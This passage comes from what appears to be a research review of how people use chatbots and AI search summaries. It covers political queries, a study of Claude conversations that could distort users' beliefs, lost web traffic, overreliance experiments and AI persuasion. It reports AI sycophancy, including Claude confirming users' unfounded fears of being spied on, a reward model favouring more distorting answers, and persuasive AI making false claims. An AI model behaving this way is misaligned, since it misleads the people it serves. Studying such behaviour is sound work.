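Zu defined politics broadly, as anything to do with public power or government, including help with an immigration form or a complaint to a public agency. Two language models labeled the messages, and Zu compared the main model's labels with human labels for 3,000 messages. The model flagged 92% of the messages that people had labeled political, but 23% of the messages it flagged were not political according to the human labels. The 3.9% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. However, the error rates can't be applied directly to the whole collection, because political messages were much more common in the 3,000-message sample.

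Most political messages were practical requests.

| What the person wanted | Share of political messages |
|---|---|
| Information or an explanation | 64.7% |
| Help with writing | 13.0% |
| A summary, translation or other work on a document | 11.8% |
| To express an opinion or argue | 9.4% |
| Legal or agency help, party work or mobilization | Just over 1% |

In WildChat, elections and voting were the subject of only 4.8% of political conversations, or about one in 630 of all conversations. Government services and public policy were each about four times as common. This is consistent with Pew's finding that 8% of US adults used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, because someone who asks one question about a ballot among hundreds on other subjects counts toward the 8% but barely affects the share of conversations.

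If just 1% of ChatGPT's messages in mid-2025 were political, people were sending 180 million political messages a week. In Zu's data, people were seeking information in almost two-thirds of political messages, so wrong or slanted facts in chatbots' answers may matter more than how chatbots respond to people's opinions.

In WildChat, political content appeared in 2.6% of conversations with a single user message and 12.4% of those with 11 or more. Zu takes this as a sign that people work through political problems over several messages. The pattern is weak evidence for that, because a conversation counts as political if any message in it is, so longer ones have more chances to qualify. If each message had an independent 2.6% chance of being political, about 25% of 11-message conversations would count. The observed figure is about half that, presumably because people tend to stay on one subject.

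The political share of WildChat conversations also varied by region, from 2.3% in North America to 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa. It was somewhat higher in countries with less political freedom. People there may turn to AI because reliable information is hard to find, or those who used a free chatbot may have been unusually interested in politics.

Zu also compared Americans' conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump on November 6, reasoning that little else would have changed so suddenly. After the call, political messages from Americans became more likely to express an opinion, more emotional and more extreme. Conversations from other countries showed no comparable change. Americans may also have talked about politics more often, but the size of that increase depended on how Zu counted political content.

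The comparison covers whoever was using WildChat at each moment, so the same people may have become more opinionated, or more opinionated people may have logged on after hearing the result. Either way, political conversations with chatbots became more heated while many Americans were trying to make sense of the news, a change that a yearly average would hide.

### Conversations that could distort beliefs, values or actions

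How much people ask chatbots does not show whether the answers harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't match her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland when it is home to endangered species. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she doesn't really believe they matter more. Or she might ask it to write her public comment, then submit something that doesn't reflect her view.

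Losing a skill does not by itself meet this definition. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she uses GPS is no worse at seeing the world accurately or acting on her values. Epistemic risk is broader and would include people gradually losing the skill of checking facts, even if no single conversation misled them.

A person's values are rarely visible in a chat, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could distort their beliefs, values or actions. They rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe.

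| What could be distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI lets a minor error pass | The AI supports a questionable belief or gives biased information | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgments | The person occasionally asks the AI's opinion on values | The person regularly lets the AI judge right and wrong | The person hands moral judgment over to the AI |
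| Actions | The person asks for input on small decisions | The person hands over some important decisions | The person hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three severe kinds, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for values and actions were lower, but each was above one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs if the same rate applied.

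The combined rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of the conversations. ChatGPT's users do much less coding and ask more about their own lives, so it might have a higher overall rate than Claude even if its answers were equally good.

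Claude risked distorting people's beliefs more often by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, or by being precise about things nobody could know, such as what someone else was thinking, than by making things up. In one group of conversations, people described ordinary events such as technical glitches as signs that someone was spying on them, and Claude told them they were right. In another, people asked for romantic messages to send word for word, sometimes more than 50 times in one conversation, along with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying.

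The researchers also looked for evidence that harm had occurred, such as a person acting on a false belief or saying she regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, of distorted actions in 0.018%, and of distorted value judgments in none. They regard these figures as minimums, because most people who regret following advice probably don't come back to tell the chatbot.

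### How accurate the rare cases are

One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. The first model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential or with related risk factors, such as a user in crisis.

More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This test is easier to pass than it appears, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" on the four-level scale would be within one level except when the right answer was "severe." Small mistakes also matter more when measuring something rare. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe. The differences between subjects are more reliable than the exact severe rates, because they are large and are based on many more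 conversations.

### Why the rise during 2025 is hard to interpret

You can't tell from a single week in December whether conversations like these are becoming more common, so Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that users chose to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, especially after May 2025.

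Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May. These new models may have agreed with people more often, but the only evidence for this here is the timing, and the researchers do not blame any particular model. New releases also attract new users and new uses.

The people giving ratings may have changed as well. Suppose moderate or severe potential appears in 1% of rated conversations about software and 8% of those about relationships. If ten in every hundred rated conversations switched from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by 0.7 percentage points, even if Claude's answers on each subject stayed the same. This could happen because more people were asking Claude about their relationships, which would put more people at risk, or only because those who did had become more likely to rate their conversations, which would leave the risk unchanged.

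A third possibility is that people came to trust Claude more and so confided in it and deferred to it more, which would be a real increase in reliance. No one can tell from the rated conversations how much each cause contributed. Drawing a random sample every few months, like the one the researchers drew in December, would at least remove the effect of who chooses to rate a conversation.

### People liked the risky conversations

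Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation, whether the potential was for distorting beliefs, value judgments or actions.

People may enjoy being told they are right. They also rate a conversation before they see its consequences. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me," but by then they might already have clicked thumbs up. Another possible explanation is that people who talk to a chatbot about personal matters give kinder ratings, whatever the quality of the answer, than programmers, who usually find out within minutes if the code doesn't work.

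The 2025 study used a classifier to judge how satisfied ChatGPT users seemed. There were 4.45 good interactions for every bad one when people asked questions, and 2.76 when they wanted something done. People asking questions may have received better answers, or they may have been less able to tell when an answer was wrong.

This matters for future models because companies use people's preferences to train them. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for distortion. A company that relied heavily on ratings could make its chatbot more misleading while its popularity and satisfaction figures rose.

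### What company records cannot show

Company records describe accounts, and the published data omits some of them. Signals leaves out people who say they are under 18 and people who have told OpenAI not to train on their messages (OpenAI, 2026). The second group probably includes people who are careful about privacy, and they may well ask more sensitive questions than everyone else.

Each company also sees only its own product's records. OpenAI can't tell whether someone who leaves ChatGPT has moved to Google's Gemini or stopped using AI. Someone who uses both appears in both companies' totals, so adding the totals would overstate the number of people using chatbots. The mix of questions also differs between products, so one product's records can't show what people ask another. Programming, for example, makes up a large share of Claude's records.

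Most importantly, the record usually stops at the answer, so it doesn't show what people do next. Two people might ask ChatGPT whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure medicine and get the same reply. Their records would be identical even if one then took the pill and the other called a pharmacist.

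## Search and web-traffic records

Chatbot companies' records leave out AI answers that people didn't ask for, such as AI search summaries, which Google calls AI Overviews. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 60% of US adults said they read such summaries and 49% used chatbots, so at least 11% read summaries without using a chatbot. Google reported more than 2 billion users of its summaries worldwide in July 2025 (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*).

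When an AI summary appears in search results, people click through to other websites about 40% less often. Visits to news sites and Wikipedia have also fallen, but AI summaries probably explain only part of the decline.

Browsing panels and server records each capture part of a search. A panel shows what its members did after searching, even if they closed the browser. A website's server counts every visitor and often records where they came from, but it has no record of someone who read a summary and didn't visit the site.

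### The baseline from March 2025

The 900 adults in Pew Research Center's browsing study made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. When Pew reran the searches in April, 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. When there was a summary, they clicked a source cited in it on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary, compared with 16% of visits without one.

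Pew counted a click when the next page a person visited matched a link in the rerun results. If Google's results had changed by April, Pew could have missed real clicks. Pew also collected only the first three sources in each summary. The click rates are therefore probably somewhat too low, though changes in Google's results would affect pages with and without summaries alike.

A bigger difficulty is that the searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't. Summaries appeared on 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "facebook" wants a website, while someone who asks a question may only want an answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the same data for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. Its model implies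 that the odds of a click were roughly half as high when a summary appeared on a short keyword search, and about a fifth lower when one appeared on a ten-word question. The paper makes no causal claim, because the searches could still have differed in other ways.

### An experiment that removed the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment to test cause and effect. In January and February 2026, 1,065 US adults installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 396 of them, the extension left Google unchanged. For 374, it hid every AI summary and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. In the first two groups, more than 95% of people noticed no change or weren't sure.

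On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked through to other websites an average of 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose summaries were hidden. That is 38% fewer clicks, a figure Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. People clicked through to no other site in 72% of searches with the summary shown and 54% with it hidden. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no summary, which is strong evidence that the summaries caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared.

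These results also suggest that Pew's comparison was not badly biased by differences between the searches that produce a summary and those that don't. Among people who used Google as usual, searches with a summary led to 40% fewer clicks than searches without one, almost the same as the experimental effect.

Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches, so they reduced clicks across all searches by a smaller amount, roughly 15%. People didn't make up for this by searching more.

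Agarwal and Sen recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only active users of Chrome on a desktop computer. The effect could differ on phones. Results for AI Mode are less reliable, because many people in that group dropped out or found ways around it. Those who stayed clicked through even less.

### How often summaries appear

Estimates of how often AI summaries appear vary widely because researchers use different searches. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) ran the same 12,000 searches in 2024 and 2025, so any change came from Google rather than from people's search habits. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches trending in the United States.

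| Study | Date | Searches, all in the US | Share with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | 2024 | Fixed set | 42% |
| Aral and colleagues | 2025 | Same fixed set | 67% |
| Pew Research Center | March 2025 | Made by panel members | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | January to February 2026 | Made by participants | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | March to April 2026 | Trending | 14% |

The figures from Pew and from Agarwal and Sen are the best guide to what people see, because they come from people's own searches. The rise from 18% to 42% may partly reflect differences between the two groups of people, but the fixed set of searches shows that Google was also expanding its summaries.

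The 14% is low because about half of the trending searches were about sports and most were a few words long. Google showed an AI summary for 65% of the trending searches phrased as questions, close to the 60% Pew found a year earlier.

The share of searches that show a summary also varies by subject. Xu and colleagues found summaries on 40% of trending science searches, 27% of health searches and 7.5% of political ones. Google can change these rates without announcing it. In the fixed set, the share of Covid searches with a summary rose from 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. Aral and colleagues link this to a change in US government policy on misinformation, but two snapshots a year apart can't show what caused the rise.

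Google's AI summaries spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025. They appeared on 55% to 70% of the fixed searches in most of these, but on only 7% in Iceland. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had none. Google launched them in France on July 22, 2026 (Fernandez, *AI Overviews*, 2026). In China, the search engine Baidu shows similar summaries. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found them on 82% of 500 Chinese-language searches, but the researchers chose the searches, so the share in everyday use may be quite different.

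### Visits to news sites

Chartbeat, which measures traffic on publishers' own pages, found that visits from Google Search to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steep a fall as the year before (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). Ziff Davis, a large publisher, reported a fall of about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK's competition authority that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%, presumably its worst case rather than its average (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*).

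Summaries alone probably can't explain a 40% fall in one year. In the experiment, summaries reduced clicks across all searches by about 15%, and even a summary on every search would have reduced them by only about 40%. Google also shows few summaries on political searches and turns them off for some breaking news. However, publishers could lose more than other websites if they usually appear in the top three results, where losses were largest.

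Visits from Google may also have fallen because Google changed how it ranks or selects articles. Chartbeat found steeper falls in visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles that people read without searching (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*). Summaries above search results can't directly explain those falls. People may also be watching videos on social media instead of searching for news. Counts of visits from Google can't separate these causes.

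Direct visits to publishers grew over the same period, so publishers did not lose a reader with every search visit they lost. This growth also makes search's share of traffic a poor measure of displacement. Search's share of North American publishers' page views had fallen to 12% by the third quarter of 2026, but Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, points out that a share can fall even when the number of visits does not.

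The starting date can also exaggerate the decline. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows US visits to top news sites falling 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. But the US held a presidential election in November 2024, when interest in news was unusually high. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. But Google didn't introduce AI summaries to all US users until May 2024, about two years into that period.

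Chatbots send more readers to publishers than they used to, but Aral and colleagues cite estimates that these visits are too few to make up for the clicks lost to summaries.

### Visits to Wikipedia

In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported that people were viewing about 8% fewer pages than in the same months of 2024. It blamed generative AI and search summaries, according to Pew Research Center. To count views by people, the foundation has to exclude bots, which viewed more than 88 billion pages in 2025. If it mistakes a growing number of bots for people, the true fall is larger than 8%, according to an article in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. Its author doubts that AI summaries are the main cause and blames a generational shift from searching and reading to scrolling.

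Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, tried to isolate the effect of Google's AI summaries. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France until at least 2025. The researchers therefore used Wikipedia's counts of visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024 to compare traffic to about 500,000 English articles with traffic to the German versions.

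After the launch, average monthly search visits fell by 15.7% for the English articles and 10.8% for the German ones, so the ratio of English to German visits fell by 5.45%. A similar comparison with French articles gave a fall of 4.82%. The average of the two estimates implies about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia a month. Some papers still cite the 15% fall reported in an earlier version of the study.

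Visits in German, where summaries were not yet standard, fell about two-thirds as much as visits in English. Seasonal changes, chatbots and social video could all have contributed. The comparison removes the effects of these causes, and of undetected bots, as long as they affected both languages equally. It can't rule out a change in Google's rankings that affected mainly English results. The estimate is also sensitive to small differences in trend. It stays clearly below zero only if visits in the two languages would otherwise have diverged by no more than about 35% to 40% of their largest monthly change before the launch.

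*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the study's measure of search visits. The 5% fall could also understate the effect on people who saw summaries, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and many searches there produced no summary. If the whole fall came from American readers, their search visits would have dropped by about 13%.

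### Question-and-answer sites

AI has had opposite effects on two large sites where people answer each other's questions. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite two 2024 studies that found fewer questions and less participation on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, after the launch of ChatGPT, which could answer programmers' questions directly. They also cite a 2026 study that found more comments and more commenters on Reddit after exposure to Google's AI summaries, which often link to Reddit and so may bring it new readers.

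The trends on Stack Overflow and Reddit are both hard to interpret. Programmers may be asking ChatGPT mainly the easy questions that Stack Overflow had already answered many times, in which case the site loses little of value. On Reddit, some of the new commenters could be bots, which would make the discussion look healthier than it is.

### What a lost click means

People who leave a search page without clicking may have found what they needed, which search engineers call "good abandonment." *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a change to a search engine's ranking that lowered a click-based measure but raised predicted good abandonment. People's longer-term use showed no conflicting sign. In another experiment, clicks rose and predicted good abandonment fell. The predictions come from a model, so they don't prove that the search engine served people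 better or worse.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people whose summaries were hidden said they found information just as easily, and they rated the results just as highly. According to *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), Google's head of Search said in 2025 that the quality of clicks had risen. But people who clicked through to a website stayed just as long whether or not they had seen summaries. These findings suggest that the summaries brought little benefit that users noticed, though people often can't tell whether an answer is right.

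Some of the lost clicks would not have been checks, because without a summary people usually click a result to get an answer, and many would read one page and believe it. Clicks on the sources cited in a summary are a closer measure of checking. According to Radsch, they made up about 7% of clicks to other websites on searches with a summary, or about three clicks per 100 such searches.

Xu and colleagues compared 98,020 claims in AI summaries with the pages cited for them and found that 11% lacked support, so checking the sources would sometimes matter. The average summary made about 13 claims, more than one of them unsupported. For 7% of all claims, the cited pages didn't mention the point, so some of these claims may still be true. For another 4%, a cited page contradicted the claim or the sources disagreed.

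### How lost visits could weaken AI answers

AI summaries depend on web pages whose publishers often need visitors. Xu and colleagues found that at least half of the pages cited in summaries carry display advertising, which earns less when fewer people visit. Business Insider laid off 21% of its staff after losing search traffic, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell 90%.

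Wikipedia has no advertising, but its editors and donors come from its readers. The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 says visits from Google are in "structural decline" and that this could reduce revenue and editors' motivation. It estimates that Wikipedia has 1.5 billion monthly readers, 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors. If 5% of readers left, and they were as likely as the rest to donate or edit, Wikipedia would lose about 385,000 donors and 14,000 editors. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since people who are satisfied with a two-sentence summary are presumably less likely to edit Wikipedia.

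With fewer reporters and editors, AI answers could get worse, as in the earlier example of the town that lost its newspaper. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe this feedback loop as a possibility but measured only its first step, the loss of visits. Agarwal and Sen note that publishers could speed it up by withholding their work from AI systems. Government websites would probably suffer less because they don't depend on advertising. They made up 6% of the sources in the summaries Pew examined, compared with 2% of ordinary results. Local news sites, which often have no substitute, would be more at risk.

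## Experiments on what happens when people rely on AI answers

Experiments can show whether an AI answer changed someone's mind, which records of searches and conversations can't. Researchers randomly assign some people to use AI, compare them with people who don't, and often know in advance which of the AI's answers are wrong. In these trials, people usually accept what a chatbot tells them and often miss its mistakes. They do worse when researchers rig the chatbot to be wrong. But in a British study of political knowledge, ordinary chatbots informed people about as well as web search did. Chatbots can also change political opinions, though far more when people are paid to discuss politics with them than in everyday use.

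### Puzzles with an AI that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Its experiments, with 1,372 people in all, used seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

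In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory. A third worked alone, and the rest could ask ChatGPT for help. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

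People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to ChatGPT solved 71% of the puzzles ChatGPT got right and 32% of those it got wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone.

The 80% figure overstates how gullible people were, because ChatGPT's wrong answer was always one that people tend to reach on their own. They followed ChatGPT on about 42% of the puzzles it got wrong, but they scored only 14 percentage points lower on those puzzles than people working alone. So about two-thirds of the wrong answers they copied would probably have been wrong anyway.

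Access to ChatGPT raised overall scores slightly, to about 51%. Based on these figures, access would have raised scores as long as ChatGPT was right more than about 36% of the time, assuming people followed its answers just as often.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether people do better when they are paid for correct answers. They recruited 450 people online and offered about half of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. People in this group also learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and solved 46% of the puzzles that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 31%.

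They still did worse with bad advice than on the puzzles they tried without AI, 64% of which they solved. Because they did so well alone, ChatGPT had to be right about 53% of the time to help them. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, and prompt feedback is rare in daily life, where someone who gets a wrong explanation of a rash may never find out it was wrong.

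### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people could always decline to answer, a choice Shaw and Nave didn't measure. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Little text online describes such details, and the AI model in the experiments got nearly all the questions wrong.

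The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer. In the paid groups, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| AI on request, answers written in advance | No | 44% | 3% |
| AI on request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% |
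| | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| AI on request, with reminders of the payment | No | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the experiment with confidence ratings, unpaid people without AI got 28% right and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. Unpaid people with AI got 10% right and rated their confidence at 76. Payment made people ask for advice slightly less often and raised the AI group's accuracy to 17%, well below the 33% that paid people got without AI.

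The experiment that displayed the AI's answer automatically most closely resembles an AI search summary. Participants accepted wrong answers they hadn't asked for, so the effect doesn't depend on choosing to consult a chatbot.

The participants may have been reasonable to rely on the AI. Most had presumably found chatbots right far more often than wrong, and they couldn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would fail. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. If participants had used one of those models, replacing "I don't know" with its answer would often have made them correct.

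### Videos that people could have watched

People in a study of online video could check answers, unlike those in the film experiments. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people in the United States and Britain nine questions each about YouTube videos of up to five minutes, on subjects such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some could only watch the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had access to the videos. For some of the people with the assistant, it gave correct answers in the first two rounds and then, without warning, plausible wrong ones in the third.

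The deceptive assistant did the most harm to people who hadn't watched the part of the video that contained the answer. Without AI, they got about half of the questions right. The helpful assistant raised their accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points, while the deceptive one lowered it to about 20%. Among people who had watched the relevant part, the deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points.

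That pattern suggests looking at the original source protects people, but Møller and colleagues let participants choose whether to watch, so those who watched may have been more careful in general. In the deceptive round, people answered about 45% of questions on short videos and 60% of those on longer ones without seeing the relevant part, although they could have reached it with one click.

Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 whether people used the helpful assistant, the deceptive one or no assistant. AI had raised confidence in the other two studies, but it probably didn't in this one because confidence was already near the top of the scale. The study didn't test whether paying people for accuracy would help.

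### What people miss, and what helps them notice

Omissions are even harder to notice than false statements. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch asked 500 people to plan events such as a camping trip. The researchers deleted an important step from advice written by ChatGPT, then offered the advice to many of the participants. People who relied on it wrote more detailed plans but often didn't notice the missing step. When the researchers assigned the advice at random, the people who received it became more confident in the AI and in their own planning.

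The way an AI tool presents its evidence also affects how quickly people check its answers and whether they catch errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied people checking facts that an AI had extracted from documents. Some could read the whole document, some saw only the relevant passage, and some saw an explanation written by a language model. People with the passage judged answers about as accurately as people with the whole document, and they worked faster. The explanations also saved time but made people less likely to detect errors.

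Links can make people trust AI answers more even if they don't open them. In a large experiment on AI search, Aral (2025) found that people who trusted AI more spent less time evaluating its results. Møller and colleagues report that, in the same work, adding links raised people's trust even when the links were wrong or invented.

People may also prefer a less reliable chatbot. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and a version told to agree with the user 9%. In a separate test, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one.

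These people hadn't seen its test results, so they were judging its manner. They changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they used. But with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

### How often a real chatbot is wrong

The AIs in these experiments were far less accurate than real chatbots are on most subjects. Shaw and Nave's AI was wrong on about half of the puzzles, the deceptive video assistant was wrong on more than 90% of the questions in its last round, and the AI in the film experiments was wrong on nearly all questions. Real chatbots averaged 88% accuracy in the multiple-choice test on BBC news stories.

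If the AI in Shaw and Nave's first experiment had been right 90% of the time, and people had followed it as often as they did, they would have solved about 67% of the puzzles, compared with 46% without AI. The real benefit could be smaller or larger, because people might consult a more accurate AI more often and examine its answers less. The experiments measure the harm from a wrong answer but provide little evidence about how often people receive one.

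Shaw and Nave compared people using AI with people working alone, but a person with a question about taxes or vaccines would usually search the web. Møller and colleagues describe an experiment by Spatharioti and others that compared AI search with ordinary search. People using AI finished faster and were about as accurate when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

### Political knowledge in Britain

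The best evidence on ordinary chatbots comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues first surveyed 2,499 adults in the four days after the general election of July 4, 2024. Among the chatbot users, 32% had used one to look up political information around the time of the election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters.

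Luettgau and colleagues describe this as information relevant to people's electoral choice, but their results use a broader category, "UK current affairs or political issues." When asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, only 9% of respondents named chatbots, compared with 54% who named television and 29% internet search. Some people who ask a chatbot about something in the news may not think of the chatbot as a source of political information. Among those who had used a chatbot for politics, 87% considered it accurate.

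The researchers then ran trials with a separate group of 2,858 people. In the main trial, 1,147 of them researched two of four issues (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19), using either a search engine or one of three chatbots. Before and after, they rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about all four issues. Changes in their answers on the two issues they hadn't researched showed how much their answers would have changed without the research.

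Chatbot users and search users both came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by almost the same amount. This held for all three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a model from the French company Mistral). Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, and search users about 20.

The result is less precise than "the same amount" suggests. Luettgau and colleagues estimate the effect of researching an issue at 0.26 and the difference between chatbots and search at 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. The researchers treat the two as practically equivalent because they had decided in advance that a difference below 0.05 would be negligible, but the plausible range extends well beyond that. The best estimate is still that the two are about equally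 effective, and the trial gives no sign that chatbots misinformed people.

In the other trials, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to agree with whatever the person already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned, compared with ordinary GPT-4o.

These findings are compatible with the experiments on faulty advice, because people in both seem to have absorbed much of what the AI told them. In the British trials, though, most of it was presumably true. Websites also cover the four issues heavily, so the results are more informative about national debates than about local candidates. Several chatbots did badly on local candidates in the American voter-guide test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* adds that the research covered one country, one election and short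 sessions, and that each new model may behave differently.

### Chatbots against professional persuaders

Learning facts from a chatbot is different from talking to one that is trying to change your mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three of four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

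| Persuader | Average shift toward the persuader's side, compared with control |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders tested in the first two experiments was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI.

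The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were hardly more likely to say their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. This is some of the strongest evidence that people don't notice errors, because the AI models made these errors without being told to deceive. Accuracy varied widely by model, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less accurate.

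AI also influenced what people did. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

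### Eight weeks of hidden argument

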